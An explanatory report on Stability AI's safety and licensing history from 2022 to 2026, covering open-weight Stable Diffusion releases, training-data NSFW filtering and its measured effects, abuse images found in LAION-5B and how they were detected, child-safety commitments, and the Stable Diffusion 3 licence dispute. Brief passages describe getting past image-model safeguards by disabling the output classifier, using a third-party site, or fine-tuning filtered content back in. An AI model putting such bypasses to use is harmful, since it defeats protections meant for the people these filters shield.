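# Stability AI's safety and licensing practices from Mostaque to Akkaraju, 2022 to 2026

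## Open release in 2022 and the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI is a London company that develops generative AI models for images, video, audio, 3D objects and text. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models. Given a written description, called a prompt, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture fitting the description remains. The company released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with open weights, meaning that it published the numerical parameters that the model acquired in training and that determine what it can produce. Anyone can download a model released this way, run it on their own machine, and train it further on new data to make a variant, known as a fine-tune.

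Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI in 2019 and led it until he resigned in March 2024, so he was in charge during all the Stable Diffusion releases of 2022 and 2023. Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, then ran the company as interim co-chief executives. Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive in June 2024.

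Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse prompts, close accounts or withdraw the model. Stability AI withdrew version 2.0 from DreamStudio, its web service, in early 2024, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in a copyright and trade mark suit that Getty largely lost. But copies that people have already downloaded keep working. The original download page for version 1.5 had disappeared by the time *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) listed the models it tested. Yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) still counted 37,075 models tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning nude, sexual or otherwise explicit) in the version 1 family on Civitai, a site where users share fine-tunes. A developer that releases weights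 therefore has most of its influence beforehand, when it chooses the training data and writes the licence.

### The first releases

Robin Rombach and others in a research group at LMU Munich developed latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, with Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI video tools. Mostaque agreed with Rombach to give the Munich researchers access to Stability AI's rented Amazon computing cluster, where they trained the model. Researchers received the model on 10 August 2022 and the public on 22 August. According to Stability AI, people had downloaded it more than 200,000 times by mid-October.

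Stable Diffusion 1's training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion image links and captions assembled by the German nonprofit LAION. LAION had labelled the images it thought inappropriate but left them in so that each developer could decide what to do with them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the makers of Stable Diffusion 1 kept these images. The developers acknowledged in the documentation published with the model that the dataset contained adult material.

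Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with the model. One was the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which let people use the model free of charge, commercially or otherwise, subject to a fixed list of forbidden uses. Anyone sharing a copy had to include the licence, and anyone offering the model through a service had to show it to their users. The licence also made users responsible for using the model ethically and lawfully. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable once a model is released, because the developer cannot see what people do on their own machines.

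The other safeguard was a classifier that checked each finished image and withheld any it flagged as unsuitable. It was on by default, but the announcement described its settings as easy to adjust, and both home users and commercial services could run the model without it. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts they knew would trigger the classifier, entered them on Lexica, a public site that had added image generation, and received the images.

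Mostaque defended open release mainly by arguing that it allowed scrutiny and encouraged competition. "Open models and open datasets will help to improve safety through transparency," he wrote in Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, which introduced a 2023 letter to the US Senate. He added that they would foster competition and put the technology in the hands of workers and firms across the economy. *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Stability AI, 2024) set out the reasoning at greater length in March 2024, the month he left. In it, the company argued that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults and correct them, while users of a closed one must trust its developer. It also argued that small developers can build on a published large language model and avoid the cost of training one from scratch, which might be nearly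 $5 million. The company conceded that a developer may have limited knowledge of, or control over, what others do with its models.

That lack of control worried Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California. On 22 September 2022 she urged the White House's national security and science offices to restrict access to such models, possibly through export controls. She argued that misuse had been predictable and that Stability AI had done nothing discernible to prevent it. Within three weeks, the Foundation for American Innovation published a rebuttal, *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

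### Who released version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face, the main public host for AI models. Stability AI asked for its removal and called the upload a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee posting as julien-c made the request public in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to explain themselves.

Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He described the model as a continuation of research by Esser and Rombach, already available under the OpenRAIL licence, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's own *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August partly supported his account, as it had credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work. One commenter added that the licence grants everyone an irrevocable right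 to distribute the model and anything derived from it, and that 1.5 was made by further training earlier public versions. Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request soon afterwards.

Several people in the thread speculated that the company had been holding 1.5 back until it could make explicit pictures harder to produce, and they blamed Eshoo's letter for the delay. Stability AI did not give its reasons there. It later said that the release was not its own. In the 2024 submission, it attributed version 1.0 to the Munich group and 1.5 to Runway, and dated its exclusive control of development from version 2.0. The High Court likewise called 1.5 "unofficial". Stability AI had announced and promoted versions 1.1 to 1.4, which were just as unfiltered, but it did not choose to publish 1.5.

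### The filter in version 2

Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. It had trained the model from scratch, this time removing explicit images from the training data first.

LAION's detector gives each image a punsafe score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the image is NSFW. The developers removed every image scoring above 0.1 before training. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the documentation accompanying the published weights, calls this setting "conservative". The developers also removed images below a certain aesthetic score, for reasons unrelated to safety. The base model then trained for 550,000 steps on small images and 850,000 on larger ones, adjusting its weights once per step in response to a batch of images.

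A threshold that low removes many harmless images but lets few explicit ones through. If the detector's scores were accurate as probabilities, seven in ten images scored at 0.3 would be harmless, and the filter would still remove them.

Version 2.1, released in December 2022, relaxed the filter for explicit images. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry for the model, training resumed from a version 2.0 model for 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. An image scored at 0.3 was therefore excluded from version 2.0 and from the first 55,000 steps of version 2.1, but was eligible for the last 155,000. Those later steps excluded only images that the detector scored as almost certainly explicit.

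The looser filter let in much more data, but it was applied only late in training. Version 2.1 went through about 1.9 million steps, counting from when training began from scratch, and the looser filter was used for about 8 per cent of them. A reader could easily miss the change because the catalogue entry's passage on training data still gives only the 0.1 figure.

### The text encoder and the lost artists

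Early users of version 2.0 noticed that the model had lost other abilities. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name had become popular in prompts, but adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer produced pictures resembling his work. Pictures of celebrities were also poor. Many people assumed that Stability AI had filtered out Rutkowski's work and images of celebrities along with the nudity.

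Mostaque attributed the change to a different component, the text encoder, which is a separately trained model that turns the prompt into numbers that guide the removal of noise. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on data it never published. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data with Stability AI's support. If an encoder's training data rarely pairs a name with matching pictures, the name gives the image generator little information, even when the artist's works are in the generator's training set. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He denied having removed artists' works or restricted their names.

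The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* gives another explanation, that Stability AI deleted the names of famous modern artists from the image labels but kept the pictures. It offers no evidence for the deletion, and the undisputed change of encoder would explain the same symptoms. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that a wish to avoid lawsuits had played a part in the result, and reported that Mostaque was less keen to discuss that.

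### Mostaque's reason and the users' complaints

For the removal of explicit images Mostaque gave a child-safety reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on the chat service Discord, and so one or the other had to go. The argument rests on how these models work. They combine things they have learned separately, so a model that can draw children and can also draw sexual scenes may be able to put the two together without ever having seen an abuse image. A hosted service can try to catch such requests, whereas the publisher of open weights never sees them. (LAION-5B also turned out to contain actual abuse images, as a Stanford study found a year later.)

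Many users accused the company of censorship, called the new version a step backwards, and complained that it had curtailed artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned a crowdfunding campaign for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators compared the filter to a paintbrush that refuses to paint certain subjects. Some repeated a practical objection from the October thread over version 1.5, that a model trained without images of naked bodies may draw clothed people poorly.

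Mostaque replied that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model containing both kinds of image. He added that anyone who wanted the missing material could put it back by fine-tuning, because adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. He compared the base model to a pizza base that people could top as they liked.

The second answer is in tension with the first, because if users can restore what the filter removed, so can the people it was meant to stop. The filter still adds work, since somebody has to collect images and train the model on them before it can produce what was filtered out. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's article thought that only companies could afford training on that scale. Kamachee and colleagues treat this added effort as the main value of filtering, which makes misuse of an open model harder but cannot prevent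 it.

### What the tests found

Several research teams have compared the versions by giving each the same prompts and counting the explicit images. The most common test is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from Lexica by searching for terms related to sex, violence, self-harm and similar subjects. Few of the prompts are crude, and an automatic rater classed only 1.5 per cent as toxic. The team generated ten images for each prompt and counted those flagged by either of two classifiers: NudeNet, which checks for exposed genitalia, and Q16, which checks for many kinds of disturbing content. In a separate experiment, they used prompts made up of a country name or nationality followed by "body", for 50 countries, and measured how often the result was a nude.

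Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran the I2P prompts on eleven models, including four versions of Stable Diffusion. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports counts of exposed body parts in 4,703 images generated from the same prompts. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, generated ten images for each of 1,334 prompts likely to elicit unsafe pictures and checked the images with Stable Diffusion's safety classifier. They also tested SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in mid-2023.

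| Test and measure | 1.4 or 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues: share flagged, sexual prompts | 0.35 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Schramowski and colleagues: share flagged, all I2P prompts | 0.39 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Schramowski and colleagues: share of nudes, "body" prompts | 0.36 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Brack and colleagues: share flagged, sexual prompts | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 | – |
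| *Selective Amnesia*: exposed female breasts detected | 295 | – | 154 | – |
| Wu and colleagues: average share flagged | 0.209 | – | 0.144 | 0.113 |

Every measure of sexual content fell after version 1, by amounts ranging from about a sixth to two thirds. Brack and colleagues concluded that filtering "only slightly reduces" such output. That probably understates its effect on nudity. Q16 flags much that the filter never targeted and tends to flag harmless pictures, so part of their figure would have stayed the same whatever Stability AI removed. The drop was steepest in the "body" experiment, which counted only nudes. Even so, version 2 could still produce explicit pictures. Wu and colleagues got nude figures from version 2.1 with certain art-related prompts that did not ask for them.

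Brack and colleagues recommended instead leaving the training data alone and instructing the model, during generation, to steer away from unwanted subjects. On version 1.5 this cut the rate for sexual prompts from 0.29 to 0.05, far more than filtering achieved. But whoever runs the model has to switch the instruction on, so it protects only users who do not want to see such images.

The looser threshold in version 2.1 had no visible effect, with a rate of 0.22 against 0.23 for version 2.0. This is not surprising, since it applied to so little of the training. But none of these tests isolates the filter's effect, because version 2 also had a new encoder and new training data. Schramowski and colleagues call version 2 essentially a different model.

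The evidence supports Mostaque on fine-tuning. One variant in Brack and colleagues' test, tuned to produce sexualised pictures, reached 0.44. Schneider and Hagendorff generated 24,000 images with ten popular models, five from Hugging Face and five fine-tunes from Civitai, and found the fine-tunes less safe as a group. Only 18 per cent of the images from the worst fine-tune counted as safe. The ten models did not include version 2 or anything built on it, which suggests that few people were using it by 2024.

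Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms and got more than 179,000 hits for Stable Diffusion version 1, 128 for version 2 and over 300,000 for SDXL. The version 1 family had 37,075 models tagged NSFW, compared with 186 for version 2. They interpreted this as a strong association between filtering and reduced explicit use, but acknowledged that changes in architecture or in users' tastes may have contributed.

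Their ratios suggest that these other factors contributed a lot. The version 1 family had 0.49 models tagged NSFW for every untagged one, and version 2 had 0.20. That implies roughly 76,000 untagged models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, an eightyfold difference, compared with a two-hundredfold difference for tagged models. People had abandoned version 2 for nearly every purpose. Some left because of the filter and others because of the lost artist styles or the unfamiliar prompting, but the counts don't show how many left for each reason. Version 1.5 was still free to download under an irrevocable licence, so hardly anyone needed to restore explicit content to version 2, although it was possible.

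### Less disclosure from SDXL on

For version 2, Stability AI published the filter's detector, threshold and number of steps. It stopped publishing such details with SDXL, which it released in stages between April and November 2023, while Mostaque was still in charge. The High Court of Justice compared the model cards and found that those for SDXL "no longer record how these Models were trained". The SDXL cards still had a section on limitations, but it no longer included the warning about adult, violent and sexual content in the training data. Both sides in the case nonetheless accepted that every version had been trained on parts of LAION-5B.

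Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for two later models, Stable Video Diffusion (2023) and Stable Virtual Camera (2025), and found no mention of filtering explicit material from the training data. But the licences for both models have two sections prohibiting intimate images of people who have not consented. Stability AI did not reply when the researchers wrote to the developers of all ten video models in their study; only the makers of CogVideoX did.

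Stability AI's silence has left outsiders to guess whether it filtered SDXL's training data. Wu and colleagues saw fewer unsafe images from SDXL than from version 2.1 and speculated that the company had filtered the data again. Kamachee and colleagues saw explicit use surge on Civitai and inferred that the company had gone back to training on NSFW images. Both observations can be true, because a model can produce little explicit material in response to a fixed set of prompts and still be easy to fine-tune for it. But the inferences conflict, and only Stability AI has the records that would settle the question.

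## Abuse images in LAION-5B and the child-safety commitments that followed

Mostaque had defended version 2's filter as a way to keep a model from combining children with sexual content. A year later David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that LAION-5B also contained links to real child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he tried to measure how much there was and what part it may have played in training.

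### How the study worked

The work began in September 2023 with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. He had also noticed that someone reported a similar entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and that seven months passed before one of LAION-5B's engineers dealt with it.

US law forbids almost everyone to view or possess images of child sexual abuse, even for research, so Thiel's team had to find them without downloading any. The team used hash matching, in which software reduces an image to a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, uses perceptual hashes, which can still match an image after someone has resized or slightly altered it, whereas a cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy.

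Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team first selected the entries that LAION's own detector had rated most likely to be NSFW and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images itself. The matches then went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online exploitation and can legally view such material. The centre's staff removed false matches, because even one stray picture of a toaster, in Thiel's example, would have spoiled the next step.

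That step was a nearest-neighbour search. Each image in LAION-5B has a numerical representation, and images with similar subjects have similar numbers. The team looked for the entries closest to the confirmed images and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. Where PhotoDNA found no match, a classifier built by Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, estimated whether the image was uncatalogued abuse material. The highest-scoring images also went to the Canadian centre. The team also compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States.

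MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA found 27 matches in one segment of the dataset. Those matches had 2,773 nearest neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. The ones still online produced another 88 matches, but only 43 were distinct images because some appeared up to eight times.

### Why the totals differ

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), it found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The suspected instances make up about one in 1.8 million entries in the full LAION-5B dataset.

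Some press reports led with the suspected cases and others with the validated ones. The 404 Media article also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries, and *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023) puts the number of illegal images at 1,679 or more. These figures may come from different versions of the report. Stanford's repository lists seven modifications, six within a week of publication, but gives only their dates, so linking any figure to a particular version is a guess.

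All the totals are probably too low, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked were already dead and hash lists are incomplete. If the dead links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the true number would be about 43 per cent higher. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures, which would raise the number further. He guessed that the dataset held two to five times what he had found.

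### What the finding says about the models

Thiel's examination of the dataset did not measure how the abuse images affected models trained on it, which would require training comparable models with and without them. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he wrote that the amount of material did not necessarily mean it had drastically changed what models could produce, beyond their ability to combine children with sexual activity, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He was more concerned about repeated images, because a model trained on many copies of the same picture is more likely to reproduce it, and here that could mean reproducing the likeness of a real victim.

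*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's own summary, stated without qualification that the models had trained on child abuse images. That is likely for the first Stable Diffusion models, whose developers left explicit images in the training data. But those developers used only parts of LAION-5B, and a spokesperson declined to tell The Register whether Stability AI's portion had contained any abuse images.

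The NSFW scores give some idea of what the filter in version 2 would have caught. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse images his team found had scores above 0.9. Version 2.0 trained only on images scoring 0.1 or less, so its filter should have removed all of those. His remark alone leaves the later steps of version 2.1 in doubt, because their threshold was 0.98 and an image scored at 0.95 would have passed. However, LAION (2024) reported, when it reissued the dataset, that the overwhelming majority of matches scored above 0.99. The looser threshold should therefore have removed most of them too, though fewer than the strict one. LAION recorded 92 images from Thiel's list with scores below 0.95, all of which the looser filter would have let through. (The same announcement gives 0.95 as the lowest score of any match, which cannot also be right.)

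This is an inference from scores, and nobody outside Stability AI can check it against the training data. It also relies on a sample that Thiel's team drew largely from high-scoring images, although LAION later matched hash lists against the whole dataset and still found the matches concentrated among high-scoring images. Uncatalogued abuse images may be different. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), cautions that abuse material has features that other nude images may lack, such as low production value and attempts to hide where it was made, and that some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity. A general NSFW detector could therefore miss some abuse material.

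### Stability AI's reply and the call to withdraw version 1.5

Stability AI responded the day the report was published. It said that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, that the report concerned LAION-5B as a whole, and that Stability AI had trained its own models on "a filtered subset of that dataset". It also said that it hosted only versions with filters and that its services screened prompts and finished images.

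Stability AI's reply is accurate about who uploaded version 1.5. Its description of the training data fits version 2 but is hard to reconcile with the company's own versions 1.1 to 1.4, unless "filtered" referred to something other than safety. The company was also closer to the dataset than its reply implied, having funded LAION-5B's development, according to 404 Media.

Thiel wanted everyone to retire models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and to stop distributing them where feasible. Stability AI's statement about its servers did not address this request. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he told O'Brien and Hadero (2023) in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. In the same article, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre pointed out that many people already had the model on their own machines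 and that it could not be taken back. Withdrawal would still have made the model harder for new users to get, but nine days after publication Thiel knew of no platform that had removed a model.

He did not conclude that open models should be banned. His team could do the study only because LAION had published its index, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. He thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, but regretted that their makers disclosed less about the training.

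Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Two AI safety researchers had been asking the site why it still hosted the model, and they wrote about its disappearance in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). People had downloaded the model more than six million times in the month before, according to the Integrity Institute. Hugging Face said that it had not removed the model and referred the researchers to Runway, which did not reply. Civitai kept hosting version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. Stability AI repeated that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5.

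In November 2024, a case study on Thorn published by Partnership on AI (2024), an industry and civil-society group, reported that the models offenders used most to make abuse images were still those built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and further trained on adult pornography. The case study attributes this partly to the abuse images in 1.5's training data and partly to the combination that Mostaque had warned about, but it cannot separate the two causes.

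### LAION's withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION (2023) said the withdrawal was temporary, and The Register reported that the datasets would return in the second half of January. They did not return until 30 August 2024.

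One difficulty in cleaning LAION-5B was that anyone could find the links to abuse images by comparing a cleaned copy with the original. LAION therefore also removed many harmless entries. Its reissue, Re-LAION-5B, comes in a version with about 65 million fewer entries than the original and a stricter one with about 176 million fewer. People who still hold the old dataset can delete every entry missing from the new one without learning which were the suspected links to abuse images.

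LAION identified 2,236 suspected links by comparing its records with about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down, plus a list from Thiel. Matches from the three sources add up to more than that, 2,861, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list. LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands. It does not refute them, because it is an upper bound only for images that these organisations had already catalogued, and LAION's exact hashes would miss an altered copy unless Thiel's list included it. Thiel's higher guess covered the whole dataset, including images that were not on any list.

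LAION accepted the main criticism. It concluded that current filters alone could not keep abuse images out of a web-scraped dataset, and urged laboratories to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations. That advice also applied to Stability AI, which had based its December reply on filtering.

### The Safety by Design commitments

On 23 April 2024 Stability AI, then under interim leaders Wong and Laforte, signed the Safety by Design principles along with nine other companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Civitai. Thorn had written the principles with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society.

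There are three principles. Under "develop", companies undertake to address child-safety risks when they build and train a model. "Deploy" commits them to releasing it only after evaluating it for those risks, and "maintain" to responding to new dangers afterwards. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* adds 20 specific measures. Among other things, the company promised to:

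- detect, remove and report abuse material in its training data
- keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in that data
- test its models repeatedly for the ability to produce abuse images
- mark any image or video that its models produce with its origin
- include a child-safety section in the documentation of its models.

Several of the other measures, such as checking prompts, warning users and enforcing rules, work only where Stability AI runs the model. The promise about children and adult content is in effect the rule Mostaque had given for version 2, made into a public commitment that did not depend on him.

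A paper with more detailed recommendations accompanied the principles. IEEE Spectrum reports that some of the signatories co-wrote it but does not name them. Stability AI described itself as part of the working group, so it plausibly contributed to the paper, but this does not establish that the company was an author.

Signatories also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports from all of them, according to Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science. Stability AI chose to report once a year, starting in 2025, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Civitai and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, accepted the quarterly schedule and filed their first reports in July 2024.

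Stability AI also dates its partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation to July 2024, a month after Akkaraju took over, though the talks may have begun before he arrived. Through the partnership, the company could use the kind of hash list that LAION recommended a month later.

### What the company reported after a year

Stability AI published its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* in 2025, covering April 2024 to April 2025. It describes the company's work on several of the promises but gives figures for only some of them.

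| Promise | What Stability AI reported | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove abuse material from training data | Hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation found none in "a subset" of current data | 0 found; no size for the subset |
| Keep children and adult sexual content apart in training data | NSFW classifiers filter the data | None |
| Test models for the ability to produce abuse images | Staff and outside experts probe models before release | 100% tested, 0% with problems |
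| Mark the origin of images and videos | Metadata on output from its own servers, nothing in open releases | None |
| Report abuse material to NCMEC | The company reports every case it detects on its services | 13 reports |

Stability AI's reported zero for abuse material in its training data covers only the part that the company checked. Mistral AI and Metaphysic, by contrast, told Thorn that they had audited all their datasets, although Mistral's figure refers to a general NSFW filter. Even a careful developer can come across abuse material. Google reported finding some in its training datasets in 2025, before it trained on them. Stability AI's report also omitted the threshold for its NSFW classifiers, which the company had disclosed for Stable Diffusion 2. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found similar vagueness in the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large,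 released in 2024, which mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data.

Trying to produce abuse images is itself a crime in many places, which limits testing, so Stability AI used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a proxy. A British police unit that works undercover against online child abuse also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and, by Stability AI's account, could not get it to produce any abuse material. This is the most reassuring result in the report because people outside the company did the testing. But it applies to the model as released, while the 1.5-based models that offenders favoured had been trained further.

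Stability AI promised to include provenance information by default in everything its models output, but acknowledged a year later that it had not done so for its open releases. The 13 reports to NCMEC come only from the company's own services and don't cover what people did with downloaded weights. Most of those reports could reflect a handful of users, since one person can trigger several.

Thorn's annual report is not an independent check. Portnoff and Simpson let companies either answer a survey or refer to a report they had already published, and Stability AI did the latter. Thorn audited neither the survey answers nor the published reports, but companies that answered the survey could also have Thorn compare their work with their promises and list the gaps. For example, Thorn recorded as a gap that Metaphysic had not yet made testing for abuse images a regular part of development. The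 report has no such entry for Stability AI under the "develop" principle, which matters most for open weights.

Thorn's treatment of other companies suggests that it might have found a gap in how Stability AI marks images. It marked down Civitai and Mistral AI for not assessing whether their image marking would withstand deliberate misuse, because people can strip metadata from a file. Stability AI uses the same sort of metadata on its own servers. It reported that other kinds of watermark had damaged image quality and that it was still looking for better ones.

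Under its own schedule, Stability AI was due to publish a second transparency report in 2026. In November 2026, the company's safety page, *Stable Safety*, still referred to "our annual Transparency Report" but gave no year, so it is unclear whether the second report had been published.

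## The Stable Diffusion 3 licence and its revision in July 2024

For most of 2023, the OpenRAIL licence let anyone use Stable Diffusion commercially without paying. This left Stability AI with little income from models that were expensive to train. It had raised $101 million in 2022, according to VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money*. But Sacra's *Stability AI* puts revenue at $1.5 million in 2022 and $8 million in 2023, based on outside estimates rather than company accounts.

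In December 2023, while Mostaque was still chief executive, Stability AI introduced paid memberships. Its newest models stayed free for personal use and research, but businesses that wanted to run them on their own machines needed a Professional membership at $20 a month or, if larger, an Enterprise membership at a negotiated price. The company said the fees would help fund future models, and that earlier releases might remain available under their own licences. The Decoder noted rumours that the company was financially unstable.

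According to Stability AI's *FAQ for Non-Commercial and Professional Memberships*, a firm that stopped paying for its membership lost the right to use the models commercially and to sell any product containing them. Its customers might also need memberships if they received code or weights derived from a Stability AI model.

### The terms of June 2024

Christian Laforte, then interim co-chief executive, announced Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at a computer trade fair in Taipei, and Stability AI released the weights on 12 June 2024. The model has two billion parameters, few enough to run on a home computer. The company kept a version with eight billion parameters on its own paid services. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) suggested that the company did this because it needed the money, and mentioned reports that it was running out of cash and looking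 for a buyer.

Hobbyists and researchers could use the Medium model for free under a non-commercial licence. Small businesses needed a Creator licence, which cost $20 a month, capped output at 6,000 images a month, and had the same limits on revenue, funding and users as the Professional membership. A firm that exceeded any of these limits had to negotiate an Enterprise licence.

### Why Civitai banned the model

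Civitai banned Stable Diffusion 3 on 17 June, five days after its release. The ban covered the model, its fine-tunes and any other model trained on images it had generated. Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, called the ban temporary. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, he wrote that the licence gave Stability AI "too much power" over fine-tunes and over models trained on Stable Diffusion 3 images.

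His concern came from the definition of a derivative work. Civitai's lawyers had reviewed the Creator licence and concluded, according to Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape, PixArt Joins Forces with NVIDIA* (2024), that the definition covered any model trained on the output of Stable Diffusion 3, even one built on an unrelated base. They also thought that anyone downloading the model or a derivative needed a membership, and that copying one onto Civitai's servers counted as a download. Users had to stop using a derivative and take it down if Stability AI notified them that it allegedly infringed somebody's rights. The company could also change the terms on its own, effective from a member's next 30-day renewal.

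The claim over models trained on outputs was older than Stable Diffusion 3. Under Mostaque, Stability AI (2023) issued a non-commercial licence on 6 December 2023 that treated any model "based on or derived from the Model or the Model's output" as a derivative work. When the licence ended, the user had to "delete and cease use of any Software Products or Derivative Works". According to an early copy of Stability AI's documentation for *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, that model's free licence had the same name as the December 2023 licence.

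Together, these two clauses could apply very broadly. If someone fine-tuned SDXL on a thousand pictures from the web, fifty of them made with Stable Diffusion 3, the result would arguably be derived from that model's output and so subject to deletion, even if its maker had never downloaded Stable Diffusion 3. Under the December text, using a derivative work counted as agreeing to the licence. It is doubtful whether a court would hold such a person to that agreement, but a site hosting many thousands of fine-tunes had no practical way to check where every training picture came from.

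Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, complained that the terms, as he read them, denied people ownership of the fine-tunes they made. The December non-commercial licence recognised them as the owners, but Civitai's lawyers found that the Creator licence did not address the point. Ownership would have been of limited use to someone who could be required to delete the model.

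Maier was mainly worried about whoever might hold these rights later. He imagined "the new owner" coming to collect a year on, forcing creators to take down their models or pay large fees. Given the reports of a sale, the worry was reasonable. 404 Media reported soon afterwards that a group of investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had provided rescue funding. There is no sign that Stability AI itself had tried to collect fees for anyone's fine-tuned model.

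### The trouble with human bodies

Users also complained about the pictures. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* advertised realistic hands and faces, but users soon posted figures with mangled hands, extra legs and merged limbs. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) collected examples. A simple prompt for a photo of a person napping in a living room produced a deformed body, and one user reported getting one decent image in 20 attempts. The best-known failures were images of women lying on grass. The model was good at putting legible text into pictures, however, which had been difficult for earlier models.

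Many users blamed NSFW filtering. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper on the Stable Diffusion 3 series, confirms that the developers used NSFW detectors to remove explicit images before the main training. It does not give the threshold or the number of images removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was as strict as the one for version 2.

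Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* quotes researchers at AssemblyAI, who thought that the filter used for the earlier version 2 had made that model relatively worse at depicting people. Maier had made the same claim about SDXL, arguing that a model that never learns to draw genitals properly will draw odd fingers too. But nobody outside Stability AI knows how the company filtered SDXL's data, and Maier ran a site that owed much of its popularity to adult content.

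Some users reported better-formed bodies when they put explicit terms in the negative prompt, which lists what a picture should not contain. This suggests that the model had learned something about those terms, but it could have got that from its separately trained text encoders without being trained on any explicit pictures. 404 Media could not confirm the filter theory, and Stability AI did not answer its questions.

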